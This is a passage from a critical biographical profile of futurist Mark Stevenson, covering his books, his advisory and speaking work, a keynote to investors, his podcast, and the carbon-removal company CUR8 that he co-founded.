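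Liquid air may still turn out to be a good technology. In *The liquid air alternative to fossil fuels*, a BBC article republished by BusinessGhana, Shaylin Cetegen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology puts its lifetime cost as low as $45 per megawatt-hour stored, against $175 for lithium-ion. But she and her colleagues also modelled what such plants would earn in eighteen regions of the United States. The plants paid for themselves only in Florida and Texas, and only if the country cut emissions very fast, though batteries and pumped hydro did even worse.

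The main trouble was that a storage company earns its money from price swings, and in the early years the grid didn't have enough renewable power to cause them. Dearman's own company also ran out of money before its market had developed.

### What "working now" can show

Stevenson's rule is useful against people who say something can't be done, because one working case proves them wrong, however he found it. The rule is much weaker as a forecast. Of the two cases with a traceable record, one is a company that failed, though its idea survived, and the other is a school (if correctly identified) that declined and then partly recovered.

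How long something has already lasted may be a better guide to whether it will keep going. Kirkus Reviews' *We Do Things Differently* mentions the network that delivers hot lunches across Mumbai, whose workers said they knew no management theories and had only "decades of learning". The network is more than a century old, so it has survived far more than a start-up that is doing well on the day of a visit. Yet it has hardly spread beyond Mumbai, and systems change on the scale Stevenson wants would need projects that both last and spread.

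He drew a larger lesson from his travels, telling Metcalf that Silicon Valley is dull because people who work in a silo can't be creative. In his view, "true innovation comes from people living at the margins" and from the places where things have broken down most badly.

Some of his cases fit this well. Kirkus describes a man who set up the world's largest research laboratory for Lou Gehrig's disease, a fatal illness of the nerves that control movement, because his brother had it. He found that research was far behind where it should have been, and became a "guerrilla scientist" who challenged how companies discover drugs. People who suffer from a failing system have strong reasons to change it, and often know things about it that its managers don't.

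But the cases in the book can't show that innovation comes mainly from outsiders, because Stevenson looked for outsiders who had succeeded. To show that, he would have had to count the ones who failed, who are probably numerous and hard to find, and compare outsiders with people working inside large companies and universities. The same problem applies to Silicon Valley, where most start-ups also fail, and a book about only the survivors would exaggerate how much innovation comes from there.

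Dearman is also an awkward example. He was an outsider to the engine industry, but Bishop's Stortford is a prosperous commuter town, not a broken place. The British government and large companies helped fund the development of his invention, and Highview's backers include Goldman Sachs and the mining company Rio Tinto. The cases fit a more modest claim, that outsiders sometimes have ideas established organisations have missed, but usually need those organisations' money to develop them.

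### Reviews

Kirkus called the book "solid reportage" and inspirational reading for people who think they can do something better. Its reviewer noted that Stevenson offers "no overt formulas", only case studies that suggest how a determined innovator might get round obstacles. This is partly a compliment, since a formula drawn from a handful of successes would be of little use. But it also leaves readers who want to repeat what happened in Güssing to work out for themselves which parts of the story mattered.

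Ecohustler's reviewer was more enthusiastic, writing after finishing the book that "my faith had been restored", but also called Stevenson "infuriatingly upbeat" and his answer "almost too good to be true". In the reviewer's summary, nobody has to confront the big corporations or wait for them to reform, because people on the fringes are already building an alternative that will inevitably take over once it reaches a tipping point. The engine's record gives little support to the claim that this is inevitable.

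Profile quotes more praise on its page for the book, though publishers naturally choose the most favourable lines. *The Times* found Stevenson an excellent storyteller, and the *Daily Mail* thought the book worked because he "gets out there to see things for himself". Profile also calls the book "award-winning" without naming the award.

### From optimist to "possibilistic"

When his first book came out, Stevenson complained that people talked about the future as an exercise in limiting damage. He said it could instead be "a Renaissance", as quoted by The Marginalian. He was already trying to organise people around this idea. By 2011 he was a founding member of the League of Pragmatic Optimists, according to Elevate. London Speaker Bureau Asia calls him its founder and says the League set up meeting places in towns and cities where people who wanted to improve the world could find ideas and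 collaborators.

In April 2014 Stevenson gave a talk on optimism in London to the Sunday Assembly, a secular congregation that two comedians had started the year before. The talk was received well enough that the Assembly published his principles in weekly instalments, beginning with *How To Be A Successful Optimist. Principle No. 1* (2014). At this stage he thought people could learn and practise optimism together.

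By the time he met Metcalf in late 2019, he no longer wanted that label. He called himself "possibilistic", meaning that good solutions exist but nothing guarantees that anyone will use them. He explained this with the title of the western *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. The good is the solutions. The bad is what happens if people ignore them and keep the status quo, which he thought could end civilisation. The ugly is the "bloodbath" during the transition between the two.

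Stevenson already expected deadly accidents with new technology in 2011, but those were side effects of progress. In 2019 he expected the change itself to hurt people, even if it succeeded. He didn't tell Metcalf whether he meant actual violence or the collapse of industries and jobs, which call for very different preparations.

The second book supports both parts of this outlook. Its cases are good evidence that solutions exist, and what happened to Dearman's company shows how easily a solution can run out of money before it is used. Stevenson told Metcalf that his job was now "transitioning good from here to there in a workable way", and that he felt he had been training for it for twenty years.

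## Advising, speaking and carbon removal

Stevenson has done much of this "transitioning" as a hired adviser. A biography hosted by the chemicals company Dow calls his consultancy, We Do Things Differently, a "cultural change agency". It advises organisations on how to make the future better or, if necessary, how to "die gracefully". Its clients are government agencies, charities, companies and arts organisations.

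One client called him "Chief Annoying Question Asker", and he uses the title in his biographies. Speakers Associates publishes testimonials from two other clients. A manager at the GSMA, the trade body for mobile phone operators, says that he asks tough questions and pushes staff to look at the wider system around their industry. A planner at the British arm of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity, says that he puts difficult debates into language all the staff can follow, a skill he went into stand-up to learn.

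Neither of them mentions a decision that he changed. A client quoted by London Speaker Bureau is more concrete, saying that a group of software developers gave up a weekend to work on apps for their company after hearing him speak. Good questions may well change what an organisation does later, but an outsider would struggle to trace the change to him.

### The advisory posts

Stevenson's MSF title is "Futurist Without Borders". He had it by 2020, when Blackbaud, which makes software for charities, used it in an event biography. The planner's testimonial is decent evidence that he did real work at MSF.

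According to Champions Speakers, Stevenson became an ambassador in 2019 for ClientEarth, a charity that uses the law to protect the environment. The evidence for this post is weaker because it comes from biographies and press coverage that repeats them. Ambassadors often do little more than lend their name.

Lieutenant General Richard Nugee vouches for Stevenson's most surprising post, at the Ministry of Defence. In a testimonial signed as the ministry's lead on climate strategy, Nugee praises Stevenson's links to people the ministry couldn't usually reach and calls the results "potentially ground-breaking". Nugee wrote the review behind the ministry's 2021 approach to climate change, according to the University of Oxford's *Climate defence and security weird bedfellows*, so Stevenson probably advised him in 2020 or 2021.

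Other biographies are consistent with those dates. ILMC, a live music conference whose 33rd edition met in March 2021, describes him as the ministry's special adviser on climate change. By June 2023, Chowdhry (2023), in *CUR8*, was calling him a former adviser. Newer biographies describe a wider role covering "peace, national security and climate change". No ministry document that names him is readily available, so outsiders cannot tell which parts of the strategy, if any, came from him.

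His smaller posts include resident futurist at the National Theatre of Scotland and, from 2022, chair of the impact board at the investor Climate VC.

### The Virgin Earth Challenge

Stevenson was on the advisory board of the Virgin Earth Challenge by 2015, according to Elevate. Richard Branson had launched the challenge in 2007 to find a way of taking greenhouse gases out of the air and storing them safely. Virgin puts the prize at $25 million. The organisers wanted a method that could remove a billion tonnes a year and make commercial sense.

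In 2011 they chose eleven finalists from more than 2,600 entries. Two of them worked on ideas covered in Stevenson's first book. One was a company that Klaus Lackner had co-founded to develop his method of capturing carbon dioxide, and the other was the Savory Institute, which promotes the kind of grazing that the Australian farmers practised.

Virgin let the competition lapse in 2019 without a winner, after the finalists had waited about eight years. The problem was mostly the rules, because an inventor could build a machine that worked but had no way to create customers for it. A later XPRIZE contest had much easier requirements. According to Scientific American, its $50 million grand prize went to Mati Carbon, which spreads crushed rock on fields, and the winners only had to remove 1,000 tons of carbon dioxide in a year and show a plan for reaching a million.

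Stevenson spent time close to a project that failed because it lacked buyers. Several years later, he helped start a company that finds buyers.

### A talk to investors

Stevenson has given versions of one keynote for years. He gave one, *The future and what to do about it*, to investors at STOXX, a company that compiles stock market indices. STOXX's conference agenda, *The Future of Investing & Investing in the Future*, lists the talk as "Heroism and Prosperity". His slides quote a letter that the head of the asset manager BlackRock sent to chief executives in January 2018, so they date from that year or later.

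He opens with examples of people who were confidently wrong. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years, but flew two years later. A Michigan banker told Henry Ford's lawyer that the car was a fad. Harry Warner, of Warner Bros, asked who the hell wanted to hear actors talk.

Stevenson dates the banker's remark to 1927, by which time Ford had built fifteen million Model Ts. The usual date is 1903, when the advice was wrong but much more understandable.

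The next table compares predicted growth with actual growth. In 2002, forecasters expected 16% a year, and by 2004 the table shows "100% growth". The predictions for 2004, 2006 and 2008 fall to 14%, 12% and 10%, but the actual figure is 100% each time. The text of the slides doesn't label the table, but the same figures appear in *Exponential Organizations*, a 2014 business book by Salim Ismail and others, as analysts' forecasts for mobile phones.

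Even if the figures are right, the comparison is unfair to the forecasters because the table compares 16% growth in one year with 100% growth over two. Growth of 16% a year comes to about 35% over two years, while doubling in two years takes about 41% a year. The fair comparison is therefore 16% with 41% a year, or 35% with 100% over two years.

The figures can't be right for the number of phones in use, either. The world had about a billion mobile subscriptions at the start of 2002. The table implies that they doubled at least three times by the end of 2008, to at least eight billion, which was more than the world's population at the time. The International Telecommunication Union counted about four billion. Its figures show subscriptions growing by roughly 50% in each two-year period up to 2008 and by about 30% in the next. The analysts still underestimated growth every time, so Stevenson's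 point holds in a much weaker form.

It is also unclear what a list like this proves. He chose these forecasts because they had predicted too little. He could have made an equally funny list of forecasts that predicted too much, including the space hotel from his own first book. To find out which mistake is more common, he would need a list drawn up before the results came in.

Later in the talk he makes confident forecasts himself. He tells the investors that by 2030, travelling by hired driverless car will cost a quarter as much per mile as buying a new car, manufacturers will make 70% fewer passenger vehicles, and oil demand will drop by 30 million barrels a day. These numbers match a 2017 report by the think tank RethinkX. World oil demand was still above 100 million barrels a day in 2025, so the predicted drop looks very unlikely. He also warns that half the people in the room won't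 be in business in ten years.

His argument about investing is better than his argument about forecasting. He says that businesses do $7.3 trillion of damage to nature each year without paying for it, and that paying would eliminate a third of their profits. If governments start to charge for the damage, companies that cause a lot of it are overvalued. He therefore tells investors to back companies that "understand the reality and are doing something about it".

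This argument about risk is reasonable whether or not anyone was wrong about aeroplanes, but it depends on governments acting. Stevenson values the world's fossil fuel reserves at zero, but in support he quotes Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, who said only that most of them can't be burned. He also cites research in which sustainable companies outperformed others, although he had told the same audience that past performance is no guide to the future.

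Speakers Associates now markets him to leaders who "can no longer rely on prediction", a phrase that describes his advice better than it describes these slides.

### *Jon Richardson and the Futurenauts*

On the podcast, Stevenson talks with someone more sceptical than a conference audience usually is. Jon Richardson (2020), who bills himself as the "Ultimate Worrier", describes lying awake over food shortages, killer robots and whether his children will see a real tiger. He takes these fears to two "guarded optimists", Stevenson and Ed Gillespie. He also learns that intelligent hairbrushes, which he thought nobody had made, already exist. Stevenson had shown the investors one, the Kérastase Hair Coach.

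Richardson's introduction claims that industrial farming has left the soil with fewer than a hundred harvests. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data looked into claims of this kind in 2021 and found no scientific basis for them.

The first episode came out on 15 April 2020, during Britain's first lockdown, according to Keep It Light Media's *Jon Richardson and the Futurenauts* (2020). By August 2026 the show had released 74 episodes, about one a month, on AI and many other subjects. The sixth series includes an episode on life after oil. TuneIn's *Jon Richardson and the Futurenauts* also lists one in that series with Jojo Mehta, who campaigns to make ecocide (the mass destruction of nature) an international crime.

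### How CUR8 began and what it sells

Stevenson co-founded CUR8 with Marta Krupinska, its chief executive, and Gabrielle Walker, its chief scientist. Krupinska had earlier co-founded the money transfer company Azimo and run Google for Startups in Britain. Walker is a former climate editor of *Nature*. Krupinska told Maddyness that the three were introduced in September 2021, and that Walker and Stevenson had found that neither buyers nor policymakers understood carbon removal.

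The company is slightly older. Companies House's *Company Overview for CUR8 EARTH LIMITED (13331991)* lists Walker as a director from April 2021, with two men who left a year later. Stevenson joined the board in July 2022 and Krupinska that September.

Investors led by GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company, put £5.3 million into CUR8 in 2023. Airbus Ventures led another round in 2025, according to *CUR8 Raises Seed Round Led By Airbus Ventures*. An aircraft maker has an interest in carbon removal because nobody yet has a good way to fly long distances without emissions.

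CUR8 sells credits, each representing the removal of one tonne of carbon dioxide. Buyers have to choose among more than twenty removal methods and about two thousand developers, many of them start-ups that may never deliver. CUR8 screens projects on over 150 data points, according to Puro.earth, which certifies removals. CUR8 then combines several projects into a portfolio, so that one failure doesn't leave the buyer with nothing. In many deals, the buyer signs an offtake agreement, which is a promise to buy tonnes that the project will deliver later. The developer can use this agreement to raise money, and CUR8 has added a financing product for that purpose.

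A company that both judges credits and sells them has a reason to judge them generously. CUR8 partly deals with this by working with outside certifiers. It worked with one of them, Isometric, to choose six projects for a ready-made "2030 Portfolio", according to ESG News' *CUR8, Isometric Launch 2030 Carbon Removal Portfolio*. Krupinska told DecarbonFuse that the aim was to spare buyers having to become experts.

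### The Mercedes portfolio and the billion tonnes

In March 2026 the Mercedes Formula One team announced that CUR8 would assemble and deliver the team's expanded carbon removal portfolio. Mercedes-AMG F1's *Team Sets New Benchmark for Sustainable Leadership in F1* (2026) puts the total at about 18,900 tonnes. The portfolio includes seven new projects. Some make biochar, a charcoal that stores plant carbon for a long time, and others spread crushed rock that reacts with carbon dioxide in rainwater.

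CUR8's share of the total is smaller than the headline suggests. The team had already secured about 11,000 tonnes by July 2024, according to Green Earth's *Mercedes AMG Petronas expands carbon strategy*, so at most 7,900 are new. Green Earth's *F1 team invests in nature based carbon removal* reports that the team also has an agreement with Chestnut Carbon for about 5,500 tonnes from planting trees. If that agreement came after the July 2024 count, the new projects supply only about 2,400 tonnes.

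CUR8 says it aims to remove a billion tonnes a year. That figure seems to come from two of its other statements. It told The Next Web (2023) that it wanted to handle a tenth of all removals over the next 25 years or more, and in a job advertisement on Exit Five it gives the world's target as ten billion tonnes a year by 2050.

Mercedes will receive its 18,900 tonnes from 2024 to 2030, or 2,700 a year. Even if CUR8 had supplied all of them, it would need about 370,000 customers of that size to reach a billion tonnes a year. Stone reports in *British Airways becomes 'UK's largest' carbon removals buyer after landing $11m deal* that the airline is buying more, 33,000 tonnes over six years for $11 million. That is about $333 a tonne, and a billion tonnes a year at that price would cost $333 billion annually. NATS, which runs Britain's air traffic control, has committed £500,000 through CUR8 (NATS,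 2026), enough for perhaps 2,000 tonnes at British Airways' price.

The whole industry is tiny by the same measure. People already remove about 2.1 billion tonnes a year, according to The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal, but nearly all of it goes into forests and other conventional stores. Newer methods account for less than 0.1%, or about two million tonnes. That amount would have to double roughly every two years to reach ten billion by 2050.

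Solar power has grown at something like that rate for long periods, so it isn't impossible. But people buy solar panels for the electricity, while a removal credit gives its owner nothing to use, and most companies buy one only to meet a promise or a rule. Governments also helped pay for solar. They may yet pay for removals too, but voluntary deals with racing teams and airlines won't be enough.

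### Would buying removals delay emission cuts?

The main objection to selling carbon removals is that it may make it easier for companies to keep polluting. A company that can buy credits to reach net zero has less reason to redesign its products, and it can emit today while promising to buy the credits years from now. If the removals then fail or cost too much, the carbon dioxide it emitted will still be in the air.

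CUR8 replies that the world needs both. It says in its job advertisement that even if everything else goes right, the world will have to remove up to 220 billion tonnes by 2050. Two of its customers agree. The Mercedes team's head of sustainability says that "emissions reduction remains our priority", and British Airways' director of sustainability says in Aviation News' *British Airways to become largest purchaser of carbon removals in the UK* that aviation cannot reach net zero without removals.

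They are probably right that some removal is necessary. (The 220 billion is hard to reconcile with CUR8's other target. A steady climb from two billion tonnes a year now to ten billion in 2050 would remove only about 144 billion.) But that need doesn't answer the objection about how buyers behave, because a company can need removals for its last few emissions and still use them as an excuse for the rest.

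At $333 a tonne, a credit currently costs more than many ways of cutting emissions, so a company that only wants to save money should cut first. That incentive weakens as credits get cheaper, which is CUR8's aim. Separate targets for cuts and removals would be a better safeguard, because a company couldn't use one to make up for missing the other.

### Stevenson's role in 2026

Every current biography lists Stevenson as a co-founder of CUR8, but he may no longer do much of its daily work. He was its chief impact officer in 2022, according to Champions Speakers. He left the board on 1 May 2023, after less than ten months, and an investor joined it at the end of that month. Boards often change when a company takes new investment, and he hadn't left the company, since *CUR8 raises £5.3M to accelerate carbon removals industry* (Krupinska, 2023) includes him in a team photograph from that month.

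Speaker bureaux now place him elsewhere, at the soil health business Oath, but they disagree about his job. A-Speakers and Speakers Associates call him its director of strategy and special projects, while London Speaker Bureau calls him its global ambassador. Only speaker bureaux connect him with the company.

Oath is almost certainly the firm that named U2's guitarist, The Edge, as a co-founder in October 2025, as reported in Hot Press' *The Edge announced as co-founder of soil regeneration company* (2025). Oath sells a soil inoculant, a product containing living microbes that farmers add to their land, according to its *Bioprocess Engineer* (2026). If the director's title is accurate, Stevenson's main job at the end of 2026 is in the soil business, while Krupinska and Walker run the carbon removal company he helped to start.
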